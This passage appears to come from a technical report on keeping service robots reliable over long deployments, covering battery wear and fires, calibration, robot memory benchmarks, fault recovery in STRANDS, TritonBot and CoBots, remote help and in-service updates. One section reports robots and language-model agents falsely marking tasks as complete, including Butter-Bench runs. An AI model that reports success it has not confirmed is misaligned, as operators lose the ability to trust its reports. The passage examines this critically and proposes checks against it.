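Batteries age with use because chemical side reactions consume the lithium that stores the charge. High temperatures and long periods at full charge speed this up. In the ten-post warehouse, robots that work four hours per charge would need 60 charges a day in total, or more than 1,500 a year for each of the 14 robots. A lithium-ion battery may lose a fifth of its capacity after several hundred to a few thousand full charges, depending on its chemistry and treatment, so the warehouse might have to start replacing batteries within the first year. The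 livestream involved only about 50 charges, far too few to reveal such a decline.

A battery with a fifth less capacity runs the robot for 3.2 hours instead of four. It also takes less time to charge, so the ratio of work to charging barely changes. But the number of handovers rises from 60 a day to 75, and a robot can stumble or miss its dock during each one. If the software is still set for a four-hour shift, robots will run out of power before they reach their chargers.

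Heat can also make a robot perform worse after an hour than in a ten-minute trial, because motors and gearboxes take time to warm up. Once a joint gets too hot, its controller may reduce the current to protect the motor, which makes the arm slower or weaker. The kitchen robot might manage a full tray every morning but struggle with the same tray after a busy lunch, especially next to a hot dishwasher. Repeated heating also ages the electronics and breaks down lubricants.

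Calibration drift is a growing difference between the position of a camera or joint recorded in the software and its actual position. If the robot's head camera tilts by half a degree, the robot's estimate of where an object 80 centimetres away is will be off by about 7 millimetres, which is more than the 5-millimetre tolerance at BMW. A technician can correct this with a calibration target, such as a printed pattern of known size at a known position. The robot compares its view of the pattern with what it should see and adjusts its measurements.

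Robots that take turns at a post need calibration even more, because each one has to reach the same place despite small differences between their bodies. Figure built field-calibration tools at BMW to make its robots perform consistently. In the kitchen, a target next to the charging dock would let the robot check its calibration several times a day.

Dirt is harder to notice because a smeared camera still produces a picture. Figure 03 has a camera in each palm to see inside cupboards, but in a kitchen those lenses will be close to steam and sauce. Grease on a lens blurs the edges of a glass, so the robot misses it slightly more often than the week before. Dust can affect distance sensors in the same way, and residue on a fingertip can change its grip and its readings. Someone has to wipe the sensors on a schedule, even when the robot reports no fault.

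### Battery fires

A damaged or faulty lithium-ion cell can enter thermal runaway, in which heat breaks down its materials, the breakdown releases more heat, and gases ignite. Such events are rare because of safeguards in battery materials and management systems, according to *Cradle-to-Crisis Approach Improves Battery Safety and Performance* (Martineau, 2026), a report from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. In a tutorial on grid batteries, Sandia National Laboratories (2026) warns that the failure of one cell can affect an entire installation. A robot's battery is far smaller, but the robot carries it among people, can fall over, and often charges when nobody is in the room.

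Figure AI designed the Figure 03 battery to contain such a failure. Sensors, switches and fuses guard against overcharging, overheating and short circuits. If a cell still fails, insulation around the cells and a heat-spreading system slow the transfer of heat to neighbouring cells, and a vent stops flames from leaving the pack. The company tested this by heating a cell until it went into thermal runaway, and reports that no flame escaped. It also says the pack can survive a one-metre drop onto concrete.

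Figure says its battery has passed UN38.3, which sets safety tests for lithium batteries in transport. No standard for humanoid batteries existed, so Figure worked with a testing laboratory to adapt UL2271, a standard for batteries in light electric vehicles. It has 23 main tests, including mechanical stress, temperature and repeated charging. It is unclear whether the UL2271 certification is finished, since Figure's battery announcement describes it as "in process" in one place and as complete in another, so a buyer should ask for the certificate.

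The buyer could not tell from either certificate how a particular battery will behave after a year of fast charging and a few falls, so the site needs its own precautions. It can keep docks away from escape routes and flammable stores, leave space between charging robots, and install smoke detection that works overnight. After a hard fall, staff should keep the robot off its charger, in a separate place, until a technician has checked the battery.

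## Remembering a place that keeps changing

A robot in good repair will still drive to the wrong cupboard if its information about the kitchen is out of date. It relies on stored information for everything outside its cameras' view.

| What the robot stores | How the record begins | How the robot uses it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric map | The robot drives around the site and measures it with a laser | It compares new laser readings with the map to find its position | Someone maps the site again, or the software adds a newer version of an area |
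| Object locations | The software notes each object, with a place and a time | It looks up the object by name | A newer sighting becomes the current entry |
| Events | The software adds an entry for each action and its result | It searches by time, place or meaning | It adds a correction and keeps the old entry |
| Preferences | A person states one, or the software infers it from repeated choices | It looks up the person and the task | The person overrules it |
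| Lessons | The software summarises several failures or corrections | It searches for similar situations | An exception narrows the lesson or cancels it |

The STRANDS robots kept the same geometric map throughout a deployment. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports that walls and other fixed features were enough for a robot to keep finding its position for weeks. The software also reset the robot's position each time it docked, so errors could build up only during a single trip.

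Furniture is harder to map because it moves. Kunze and colleagues explain that deleting the old layout is risky because the change may be temporary. Some mapping software keeps several versions of an area and selects the one that best matches the current sensor readings. If staff push the tables together for a monthly lunch, the robot can reuse the map from last month's lunch for the afternoon.

Small objects move too often for that. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system, Embodied-Memorizer, that replaces an object's old location with the new one. ObsMem, the system developed in *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026), keeps every past location and marks the latest as current. It also separates what the robot saw from what people told it. If a colleague says the laptop is on the sofa, ObsMem stores the remark as a report and treats it as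 less reliable than a sighting.

The software must also decide whether two sightings are of the same object. *eMEM* (Rasheed and Kabtoul, 2026) describes a system that merges sightings with similar names within five metres of each other, then averages their coordinates. Averaging reduces sensor noise, but if someone carries a mug from the counter to a table four metres away, the mug's recorded position could end up in the middle of the floor.

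An agent can learn a lesson that is too broad. After people have moved a knife and a spoon into a drawer, Embodied-Memorizer can infer that a fork belongs there too, but this would be wrong if the office later bought a serving fork that hangs on a hook. *Physical AI* notes that software can update a memory without retraining the model, so the correction is quick.

### How quickly a belief goes out of date

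Suppose people move a particular mug every 8 hours on average, at random times. The chance that it is still where the robot last saw it, t hours later, is

P(t) = exp(−t/8)

That chance stays above 90 percent for the first 50 minutes. It is 37 percent after 8 hours and 5 percent after a day.

When the robot should look again depends on the cost of a mistake. If a look takes time c and acting on a wrong belief wastes time L, a look is worthwhile when

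(1 − P) × L > c

If a look takes 6 seconds and a wasted trip takes 60, the robot should look again once P drops below 90 percent, which happens after 50 minutes. If the robot is about to pour coffee where it last saw the mug, and a mistake would mean an hour of cleaning up, P has to be above 99.8 percent. It stays that high for only 48 seconds, so in practice the robot should look just before it pours.

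If a sofa moves twice a year on average, the chance that it is still where the robot last saw it stays above 90 percent for about 19 days. With a single expiry time for all objects, the robot would check the sofa far too often or trust the last known location of a mug, which moves more often, for far too long. The robot can use its own records to estimate how often each object moves, but it will miss a move if someone puts the object back before the robot looks again.

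The simple formula treats a move as equally likely at any hour, but the mug's moves, which average three a day, probably all happen while people are at work. If they fall between 8 am and 6 pm, the belief stays above 90 percent for only 21 minutes after a daytime sighting but does not fall overnight. The simple formula gives a mug last seen at 6 pm only a 22 percent chance of still being there at 6 am, even though the office was empty. A better version replaces t/8 with the expected number of moves since the last sighting, which the software can add up hour by hour.

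The formula also doesn't account for mugs returning to the rack, as most eventually do. Kunze and colleagues describe maps that model each small area as switching between occupied and empty, with a separate rate for each direction. If the mug averages 8 hours in the rack and then 4 hours away, it spends two thirds of its time there. A day after the last sighting, the chance of finding it in the rack is then 67 percent, not the 5 percent the formula gives, so the rack is still the best place to look first.

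Objects also move in groups. When someone loads the dishwasher, every mug on the table moves within a few minutes. If the robot finds one mug missing, it should become less confident that the others are still there, but the formula treats each mug separately.

### Maps that learn daily and weekly rhythms

The STRANDS team used a method called Frequency Map Enhancement (FreMEn) to predict changes that follow a routine. It takes scattered observations, such as whether a door was open, and applies Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into regular cycles. The result is a probability that rises and falls with time. A simple model of the chance that the kitchen is busy might have one daily cycle:

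p(t) = 0.5 + 0.4 cos(2π(t − 13)/24)

Here t is the hour of the day. The chance peaks at 90 percent at 1 pm and drops to 10 percent at 1 am. Adding a weekly cycle could lower the chance at weekends, but the robot would need at least two weeks of observations to see a week repeat. Its prediction for a public holiday would probably still be wrong.

The STRANDS robots used such predictions to plan routes. After each stretch of a route, the software recorded whether the robot got through and how long it took. FreMEn used these records to estimate the chance of success at each time of day, and the planner favoured stretches that were quick and reliable at that hour. In the same way, a kitchen robot could learn to avoid a narrow doorway at lunchtime.

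In a Viennese care home, the robot also had to learn when and where people would use its touch screen to read the menu or the news. It divided its visits between places where people were likely to use the screen and places where it was unsure. It chose the uncertain places by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the chance of use is 50 percent. The kitchen robot could use its spare time similarly, checking a shelf that has an even chance of holding the milk before one that almost certainly still holds it.

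The daily number of successful interactions rose during the care-home deployment, but Hawes and colleagues had no control group. Some of the increase may have come from residents and staff getting used to the robot.

The project has firmer numbers for another method, which grouped people's walking paths in an office. The robot tried to identify the right group from the first fifth of a new path. Its F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken matches on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.29 with one week of training data to 0.53 with five weeks. The longer stay helped, but the robot still missed about half of the correct matches.

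### Tests of robot memory in 2026

EmbodiedMemory-Bench gives a model the history of a robot's activity in a simulated home, followed by a task that depends on it. In 1,052 of its 2,554 episodes, an object moves or changes state, and the model has to act on the object's latest position or state. The other episodes involve objects seen in passing, obstacles discovered by trying (such as a locked drawer), and rules learned from corrections. Liang and colleagues put unrelated activity before and after the moment the model needs to remember.

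Gemini 3 Flash had the best average across the four groups, at 64.2 percent, but scored only 53.9 percent on episodes in which objects had changed. GPT-5.4-mini scored 25.8 percent on those episodes. Liang and colleagues examined 400 of GPT-5.4-mini's failures, 100 from each group, and found that 61.3 percent began when it acted on a memory that newer information in its own history contradicted.

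A longer history made this worse. When Liang and colleagues added as many past images as would fit, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 36.6 to 26.2 percent on a subset of 800 episodes, and each step took 39 seconds instead of 4. Embodied-Memorizer, which organises the history, raised the same model's average on the full benchmark from 35.3 to 58.9 percent.

TeleMem, a competing memory system, reached 72 percent on changed objects but only 4.2 percent on obstacles the robot had already discovered. In the kitchen, a robot using TeleMem might find the mug but keep pulling at a drawer it had already found locked.

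WorldLines, also simulated, has 310 questions about households over several days. In one case, Bob sets the coffee timer to 4:00 by mistake and the robot corrects it to 7:00. Mem0, a general memory system for language models, answered that Bob had set it to 8:30, which was his weekend routine. Mem0's top five records included at least one relevant session for 82 percent of questions, but those records covered only 38 percent of the events needed for an answer. ObsMem covered 54 percent of the needed events. It answered 69 percent of questions perfectly, compared with 53 percent for Mem0.

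Zhang and colleagues also tested plans that depended on remembered facts, and ObsMem scored 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.54 for the next best system. The test included only 21 planning tasks, and the simulator supplied the names of objects and a record of what the robot could see. A real robot would have to work these out from its cameras and would make mistakes.

Policies need memory too, for instance to count the scoops of coffee already in the machine. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated arm on 16 tabletop tasks. The best policy with a working memory succeeded 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 17.9 percent for the same base model without one. People succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but they only chose each step, and a planner carried it out flawlessly. When the simulator gave a policy the correct next step and its location, the policy reached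 84 percent. Most of the gap between policies and people therefore seems to come from working out what to do next rather than from moving the arm.

Dai and colleagues also ran a small test on a real robot arm. The best policy with memory succeeded in 25 of 40 attempts, while the policy without memory succeeded in 4.

In the original benchmark, each task's history contains only that task. Rathi (2026), in *RoboMME-Interference*, used nine of the simulated tasks and placed unrelated sessions between a useful demonstration and the moment the robot needed it. The best policy's success rate fell steadily:

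| Unrelated sessions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45.3% |
| 1 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 30.0% |
| 7 | 19.3% |

With no history, the policy succeeded 18.2 percent of the time, so seven unrelated sessions removed nearly all the benefit of the demonstration. The policy takes 32 images spread evenly over its whole history. If the demonstration is about as long as each unrelated session, only about four of those images will show it. At twenty tasks a day, the kitchen robot would accumulate seven unrelated sessions before the end of its first day.

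Rathi largely fixed the problem by adding a search step that picks out the session most similar to the robot's current view. The success rate then stayed between 43.6 and 44.7 percent, regardless of the number of unrelated sessions. But this search would be much harder in a kitchen, where Monday's session looks almost the same as Thursday's and only one of them shows the current arrangement. Rathi deliberately left out sessions that might contradict the demonstration, so the test does not cover the stale memories that a permanent site would produce.

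Rasheed and Kabtoul borrowed their tests from psychology. People who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" often remember "sleep", which was not on the list. Similarly, a robot that has seen a kettle and a fridge in a kitchen could remember a toaster that was not there. Another test checks whether the software confuses the sources of its memories. If it does, a robot might treat a colleague's remark that a jug is clean as though it had inspected the jug itself.

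eMEM scored 80.8 out of 100 over 988 questions in simulated homes, 19 points above a simple search of stored text. Rasheed and Kabtoul designed both the system and the test, and the score averages eight kinds of question, so it should not be read as a rate of false memories.

The measurements of eMEM's search are more worrying for a long deployment. At the default setting, its fast search found 89 percent of the ten closest records among 1,000, 34 percent among 10,000, and 6 percent among 100,000. The tests used random data, which is harder to search than real observations, so the actual decline is probably smaller. But a robot that stores one observation every ten seconds for ten hours a day will have 100,000 after 28 days.

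### Checking a memory before acting on it

A robot may act on an incorrect memory within seconds, whereas a chatbot's user often has a chance to notice the error before anything happens. Ding and colleagues argue that any stored information that can authorise an action needs a known source, a limit on who and what it applies to, and a way to revoke it.

Suppose someone tells the kitchen robot on Monday that on Friday it can throw out the leftovers in the blue box. On Thursday a colleague washes the box and puts a fresh lunch in it. The robot still has an accurate record of the permission, but the permission was for food that is no longer there.

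ObsMem's labels could help to catch this. A belief is fresh if the robot saw the fact directly and no later event could have changed it. It becomes stale if such an event occurs or if the information came only from a person, and uncertain if several such events occur. Conflicting evidence makes it contradicted. Zhang and colleagues use these labels to inform answers and plans, but a site could also use them to block an irreversible action until the robot has completed a check:

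1. The planner lists the stored beliefs that the action depends on, including any permission.
2. The software retrieves the source, age and label of each belief.
3. The robot looks again at everything it can see, even if the label is fresh.
4. If the situation has changed since someone gave permission, the robot asks again.
5. If it still can't settle a belief, it does something reversible, such as moving the box to a shelf for unclaimed food.

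Neither Ding and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a check like this on a real robot. There is a little evidence that the labels help. When Zhang and colleagues stopped ObsMem from using them, its score on questions about hidden facts fell from 0.28 to 0, but there were only six such questions.

The labels also depend on the robot learning that something might have changed. If the colleague swaps the lunch while the robot is charging in another room, the robot may have no event to record. It therefore also needs the time-based estimate, and should treat the belief as doubtful after three days even if nothing seems to have happened.

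Checking before every step would be too slow, since a six-second look each time would add three minutes to a thirty-step task. The site's operators should instead list in advance the actions that need the full check, such as throwing things away, pouring liquids and turning on heat. If this is left to the planner, it may also misjudge which actions are irreversible.

### Tracing a mistake to its source

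If the robot throws away the fresh lunch, someone will need the log to find out why. For each action, the log should record the beliefs the robot relied on, the source and age of each belief, the result of the last look, and the outcome. It might show that the robot relied on Monday's sighting and never looked in the box, so the check failed. If the robot did look but mistook the fresh lunch for leftovers, the fault is in its perception, and correcting its memory will not prevent a repeat.

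*Physical AI* gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The stored position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. If the log contains both the stored position and the position the camera measured as the gripper closed, a technician can compare them. A difference of several centimetres suggests a memory problem, while a close match makes the grasp or the timing a more likely cause.

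The technician should then search the log for anything else based on the faulty belief. If the software has already turned it into a lesson that blue boxes contain leftovers, correcting the original entry won't remove the lesson, and the agent may throw away another lunch.

This search is easier if people can read the records. *Learning to Forget* (2026) lists several ways robots have stored their past, including log files, databases, text and the number patterns inside a neural network. These patterns are flexible but hard to interpret, so they are a poor choice for this log.

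The original records also have to last long enough. By default, eMEM can delete the text of an observation after an hour and keep only a summary, although operators can extend this to days. Someone who notices on Monday that Friday's lunch is missing may need the deleted details. Storage space is rarely a reason to delete them so soon, since 100,000 observations took up only about 223 megabytes in Rasheed and Kabtoul's measurements. The site could keep the original records behind every irreversible action for a few months, subject to its rules on deleting data about people.

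## Detecting faults, recovering and calling for help

A good log can help a technician work out on Monday why the robot threw away Friday's lunch. During the week, the robot has to deal with most faults itself, often with nobody in the room. Suppose it is pushing the lower rack into the dishwasher and the rack jams on a fallen fork. A complete recovery has seven steps:

1. Notice the fault. The arm is pushing harder than usual, but the rack has stopped moving.
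2. Reach a safe state. The arm stops pushing and lets go of the rack.
3. Find the cause. The robot looks under the rack and sees the fork.
4. Retry or change the plan. It pulls the rack out, picks up the fork and tries again, or it leaves the rack and wipes the counter instead.
5. Ask a person. If it can't reach the fork, it asks someone to remove it.
6. Resume. It looks at what is already in the rack before it picks up another plate.
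7. Check that the fault doesn't return. If the rack jams again on Wednesday, someone should look at how the robot loads forks.

Robots depend on recovery more than you would guess from their success rates. In *The Amazing Race TM* (2020), a robot had to find a particular door on an unfamiliar floor, using directions from volunteers. It reached the door in 40 of 52 trials (77 percent), but something went wrong on the way in 37 of those 40. Without recovery, it would have succeeded in only three trials, or about 6 percent.

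### Faults that a robot misses

Some robot failures are easier to notice than others. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) uses the example of a robot that has to put a water bottle in the trash. In a slip, the robot tries the right task but fails mechanically, for instance by pushing the bottle with a closed gripper. In a lapse, it freezes on the way. In a mistake, it completes a different task, such as throwing away someone's reusable thermos.

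A touch sensor could detect the slip, and a timer could detect the lapse. The mistake is much harder to detect because every movement went well. The robot has to compare what it picked up with what the person asked for, and it may misidentify the thermos again when it checks.

*Execution Monitoring for Long-Term Autonomous Mobile Robots in Outdoor Scenarios* (Bohne and Kisliuk) describes software that checks for known problems while the robot works. Separate monitors cover areas such as the battery, docking, position and network, and any of them can interrupt the task. If the battery is too low to complete the plan but the robot can still get home, the robot recharges and then continues. If it can't get home, it notifies an operator and shuts down.

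The fault-handling software was tested in ten simulated five-hour runs, with a new fault roughly every 21 minutes. It responded as expected about 96 percent of the time, and two runs ended early because the robot could not dock. Simple remedies, such as waiting, restarting a program or moving slightly, worked surprisingly often. But the test used only faults that the monitors were meant to detect, so it provides little evidence of how the software would handle unexpected faults.

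A robot can also learn where its sensors are unreliable. *The Quest For "Always-On" Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2019) describes a method that compares plans based on camera images with plans based on a second sensor. Where the plans disagree, the software labels that part of the image as unreliable, and it can then recognise similar patches when the second sensor is unavailable.

### The STRANDS record

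STRANDS remains the main public record of indoor robots left to work for weeks. Its wheeled robots were in service for a combined 104 days and covered 116 km. They did security jobs such as checking fire doors in two office deployments, and guided visitors and assisted with walking therapy in two care-home deployments.

| | Care 2014 | Security 2014 | Care 2015 | Security 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
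| Longest run | 7 days 3 hours | 6 days 19 hours | 15 days 6 hours | 28 days |
| Number of runs | 18 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Share of permitted time spent on tasks | 39% | 18% | 54% | 51% |
| Tasks completed | 1,985 | 963 | 865 | 4,631 |

Hawes and colleagues counted a run as continuous until the robot had a failure it could not recover from or needed expert help it had not asked for. Help that an ordinary person on site could easily give did not end a run. A robot can achieve a long run by doing nothing, so they also measured how much of its permitted time it spent on tasks.

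The robot was usually permitted to work only during office hours, so the 28-day run included many nights at the dock. If it could work eight hours on each of 20 weekdays and spent 51 percent of that time on tasks, it did about 82 hours of tasks. That is still impressive for 2015, but far less than 28 days of work. Neither the length of the run nor the percentage measures how well the robot did its tasks.

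In 2014 most runs ended because the project's own software crashed or froze. The team then made its programs more tolerant of each other's failures and added automatic restarts for any that crashed or sent data too slowly. The average run grew from 28 hours in 2014 to about nine days in 2015. *Sobi* (2021) reports that another wheeled robot's errors in an early 16-day test also came mainly from its team's own software.

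Two of the seven STRANDS runs in 2015 ended because of bugs in the project's software, and one ended because a decorator switched the robot off. The other four ended because of faults in parts the team had not written or built. One of these was the 28-day run, which ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

When the robot could not move as planned, the software worked through a list of remedies. It could wait and try again, clear temporary obstacles from its map, or reverse along the path it had taken. If these failed, it asked for help by voice and on its screen. Pressing the bumper cut off the drive motors, so a person then had to push the robot clear.

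| Problem in 2015 | Recovery attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Something pressed the bumper | 325 | 177 (54%) |
| The robot found no usable route | 1,700 | 707 (42%) |
| The robot got stuck on carpet | 263 | 16 (6%) |

A recovery attempt counted as successful if the robot then went at least a minute or a metre without another failure. By that measure, the robot recovered about 14 times a day from failures that might otherwise have ended a run. The percentages understate how well it recovered, because several failed attempts could come before a success. Carpet was a weakness, since the only remedy was to drive the motors harder. Avoiding the carpet would have been better, and STRANDS had a route planner that learned to avoid places where the robot had failed before.

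### TritonBot's failures and fixes

TritonBot was a receptionist and tour guide in an office building at the University of California San Diego. *Reliability Engineering for Long-term Deployment of Autonomous Service Robots* (Wang, 2020) is unusually frank about the robot's failures and includes an operator's log from late 2019.

One failure began with a broken charging port. The docking program stopped after five attempts, as intended, but the higher-level program immediately restarted it because the battery was still low. The robot went back and forth until a student noticed and shut the program down. Wang then changed the software so that the robot would switch itself off if its battery was low and charging had failed.

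The robot also lost its wireless connection about once every three days. Wang added a script that checked the connection every minute and reset it when necessary. The robot got its own wireless access point so that nearby staff could connect to it when the campus network failed.

Wang's recommended rules for software faults are that each program should tolerate the temporary absence of any other, and that restarting a program should always return it to a clean state. In 2018 the robot's main control program broke the first rule by waiting for a logging service that had stopped responding. The wait stopped the whole robot three times before Wang found the cause.

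A very similar fault appeared in 2019 after an update to a third-party software library. The operator's log records it 14 times, and each time someone restarted the affected programs. Wang deliberately left the fault unfixed as an example of a recurring problem. In an office, people would want it fixed after the second or third time.

Automatic restarts can also hide a fault. TritonBot's speech recognition once crashed every few hours because it was gradually using up memory. It restarted so smoothly that nobody noticed until they read the logs. A site should count successful restarts as well as failures, since a rising number of restarts may be the only sign of a problem.

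Wang reports a mean time between failures of 57 hours for the 2019 deployment, about the same as in 2018, while the average repair time fell from 5.9 to 3.6 hours. The 57 hours probably include idle and charging time. The robot worked for only 195 hours, and the logging fault alone stopped it 14 times, so it averaged at most 14 working hours between failures.

Strangers caused other problems by turning the robot's head, pressing its emergency stop and turning down its speaker. In October someone muted the microphone, and the robot heard no response from visitors for a whole day. Its software could not tell a muted microphone from a quiet day. A simple self-test would have caught this, for instance by playing a tone through the speaker and checking that the microphone picked it up.

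Many of these faults are too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Wang built RoboVac, a tool that deliberately causes faults, such as noise in laser readings or camera images, so that developers can see how the robot reacts. An installer could run similar tests in the office kitchen by unplugging the dock, muting the microphone and disconnecting the network before the robot starts work.

### CoBots and help from passers-by

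The CoBots at Carnegie Mellon University were wheeled robots designed without arms, so they needed help to press lift buttons or pick up packages. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes requests for help as an ordinary part of the robots' plans.

At the lift, a CoBot asked someone to press the button, say which lift had arrived and hold the door. Once inside, it asked the person to press the button for its floor and say when they got there. If the person named the wrong floor, the robot could tell from ceiling markers outside the lift, and then asked for help getting back in. *Automatic Failure Recovery for End-User Programs on Service Mobile Robots* (2019) describes software that adds such recoveries automatically, so the person who programs a delivery doesn't have to foresee every failure.

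Between 2011 and 2014, four CoBots covered more than 1,000 km. Hawes and colleagues note that they did this in 3,199 separate runs averaging 23 minutes, partly because the robots could not charge themselves. The distance is strong evidence that the robots could find their way around, but because the runs were so short, it is much weaker evidence that they could be left alone.

Staff also had to step in when a robot lost track of its position. This happened about once every 4.8 km with an early positioning method and once every 8.1 km with a later one, according to *The Quest For "Always-On" Autonomous Mobile Robots*. On a crowded floor where only 12 percent of the robot's readings matched its map, the average distance between rescues rose from 0.6 km with the early method to 4.4 km with the later one. The two methods were in use at different times, so other changes may explain part of the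 improvement.

Veloso and colleagues report that a CoBot completed 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes during one two-week deployment. It spent a quarter of that time waiting, 62 minutes for help with lifts and 78 minutes for the people at the start or end of a task. People in the way held it up for another 36 minutes.

On those 66 trips between floors, the average wait was only about a minute, partly because the robot was a novelty and people were following it around. *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) had found that someone normally used the lift only every five to ten minutes, depending on the floor. After the novelty wore off, a CoBot waited an average of 190 seconds without finding help before it went to look for someone in an office.

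The robot used a rule from the ski-rental problem to decide how long to wait before going to fetch someone. In that problem, a skier must choose between renting skis each day and buying a pair without knowing how long the season will last. The robot waits for as long as fetching someone would take. If that is three minutes, it leaves after three minutes, so it never takes more than six minutes, twice as long as going immediately.

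The robot chooses which office to visit by weighing the distance, the chance that the person is in and willing to come, and how recently and how often they have already helped. In simulation, waiting first instead of going straight to an office halved the number of offices the robot disturbed on the busier floor and reduced it by a fifth on the quieter one.

Rosenthal and Veloso also surveyed 50 people about when they would help. If they had left their office and found nobody else at the lift, 69 percent said they would help again within eight hours. That fell to 47 percent if somebody who could have helped was already there. The requests were imagined, so the answers are only a rough guide to what people would do after six months of real ones.

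Asking works best when the helper is already doing something similar or wants the result. A person waiting for the lift loses a few seconds by helping, and a person expecting a package has a reason to load it onto the robot. The wording matters too. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) studied a guide robot that also could not press lift buttons, and found that the robot got more help by saying what it could not do than by saying what it intended to do.

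A robot shifts its work to others when it interrupts people who gain nothing from the task. If nobody was nearby, a CoBot could e-mail the whole office, according to MIT Technology Review's *next generation robot needs your help*. If 100 people each spend ten seconds reading the e-mail, they lose about 17 minutes in total, which may be more than the robot's delivery was worth. In a care home, the nearest person may be a frail resident who shouldn't push a heavy robot off an obstacle.

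### False success and repeated attempts

At the end of a delivery, a CoBot asked someone to press a button to confirm it. If nobody did, the robot marked the task as complete and moved on. Some of the 140 tasks it marked as complete may therefore have been failures it could not detect.

An agent driven by a language model can make the same error in more ways. The gateway may report "done" when the arm has finished moving, even if the mug never reached the rack. The planner may then check an image in which the dishwasher door hides the rack. Its input also includes its own plan, in which the mug should now be in the rack. This probably makes it more likely to interpret an unclear image as a success.

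The clearest examples on a real robot are the Butter-Bench runs in which a model left without confirming that anyone had taken the butter, or failed to notice that the recipient was missing. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that a robot can appear competent at each step while an early error goes unnoticed until much later. They also say that methods for making a robot stop or ask for help when it is uncertain are immature. These sources show that errors can go unnoticed, but they do not measure how often this would happen in a month.

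A separate check of the result would help, though it would also raise false alarms. Suppose the kitchen robot does 600 tasks a month and fails at 5 percent of them. A check that catches 80 percent of the 30 failures misses six. If it also wrongly rejects 3 percent of the successes, it raises about 17 false alarms, so about two in five of its warnings are wrong. Where possible, the check should use evidence that the original decision did not, such as the weight in the gripper or the view from a camera across the room.

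A robot may repeat a failed action for a similar reason. If the planner's history leaves out the failed attempt, the scene and the instruction look the same as before, and the planner will probably choose the same action. A memory system like TeleMem, which did very badly on obstacles the robot had already discovered, could cause much the same problem. An outer program can also cause the repetition, as when one kept sending the Butter-Bench robot instructions to use a broken dock. TritonBot had much the same problem without a language model, so a better model would not fully solve it.

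Retrying is often sensible, but the value of further retries falls quickly. Suppose half of all failed grasps are due to bad luck, and a retry works 80 percent of the time in those cases. The other half have a lasting cause, and a retry never works. The first retry then has a 40 percent chance of success. Each failed retry makes a lasting cause more likely, so the second has a 13 percent chance and the third only 3 percent.

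Under these assumptions, the robot should change something or ask for help after two retries. The limit has to apply to the whole task, or the planner can restart the count by repeating the instruction. For a drawer that might break, even one retry may be too many.

### Remote assistance

If nobody nearby can help, the robot can call someone elsewhere. TritonBot's developers had a tablet that showed the robot's camera view and battery level, updated every few seconds. This was enough for them to notice that someone had turned the robot's head, or that the robot was repeatedly trying to dock.

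A person who has to solve the problem needs more information. For the jammed rack, the helper should see the robot's position, what it is holding, what it was trying to do and what it has already tried. The screen should also show how old the image is, because a robot moving at half a metre per second will be 1.5 metres further on than a three-second-old image shows.

The helper should start with the smallest intervention that might work, such as answering a question ("is that a fork or part of the rack?") or choosing another ability from the gateway's list. Teleoperation, or direct control from a distance, is the most demanding option. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a robot travelling at 0.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres before the helper sees the movement, so remote driving has to be slow, especially around people.

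Only one person or program may control the robot at a time. In a reasonable handover, the robot first stops in a stable position. The gateway then blocks commands from the planner, and the helper confirms that they have taken over. Each command from the helper should expire after a fraction of a second unless renewed, so that the arm stops if the connection fails.

Returning control to the robot takes more care because the situation has changed. Bohne and Kisliuk point out that a saved plan may not work after an interruption, since its conditions may no longer hold and the robot has used some of its charge. The helper may have put the fork on the counter and moved two plates to reach it. The helper should record what they did, and the robot should check its position, look at the rack and counter again, and make a new plan before it moves.

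Sometimes nobody responds promptly when a robot needs help. TritonBot's computer failed on July 17, 2019, while the robot was standing in one place answering trivia questions, and a developer did not reset it until August 8. The failure did little harm because the robot was in a restricted area with few visitors. A robot that blocked an office dishwasher for three weeks would be a much greater nuisance.

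The site needs to decide in advance who the robot contacts and how long it waits. A CoBot e-mailed the research group after five minutes without help. The kitchen robot could do the same, then try a second person after another ten minutes. Even a single robot needs a second contact for holidays and sick days, and a site with several robots also has to plan for simultaneous calls.

The battery sets the final deadline for recovering or getting help. If the robot has 30 minutes of charge left and needs five to reach its dock, it should leave after about 20 minutes, which keeps about five in reserve. Before leaving, it should push the rack clear of the walkway if it can, and record the task as unfinished. If the robot itself is stuck, it should send its location and the last image while it still has power. A humanoid also has to sit or kneel before its battery runs out.

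## Changing the robot's software while it is in service

A robot that stays in an office kitchen for years won't keep the model it arrived with. When a helper takes over the arm to free a jammed rack, this produces a recording that developers can use to train the policy. The manufacturer will also fix faults, and the office will want new skills when it buys a new coffee machine. If the planner or the policy runs in the cloud, the provider can replace it without anyone touching the robot.

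Companies already change robots' software at customer sites. Physical Intelligence (2026), an American company that trains VLAs for other firms' robots, published accounts by two of those firms. Ultra, whose robots pack warehouse orders, went through three generations of the model (π0, π0.5 and π0.6). Weave, whose robots fold laundry, found that adding its own recordings to the general training data halved interventions per load.

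Ultra also reports a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. If that is a share of time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and those minutes become training data for the next model. These figures come from the customers and appear on their supplier's website.

More sites will soon be able to change their robots' software themselves. Physical Intelligence has opened a trial service that lets customers upload data, fine-tune a model and run it from the cloud on their own robots.

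### Learning from attempts and takeovers

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence trains a policy on its own work. One round has five steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. In some attempts, an expert takes over by teleoperation to correct a mistake.
2. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network, called the value function, learns from the recordings to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done.
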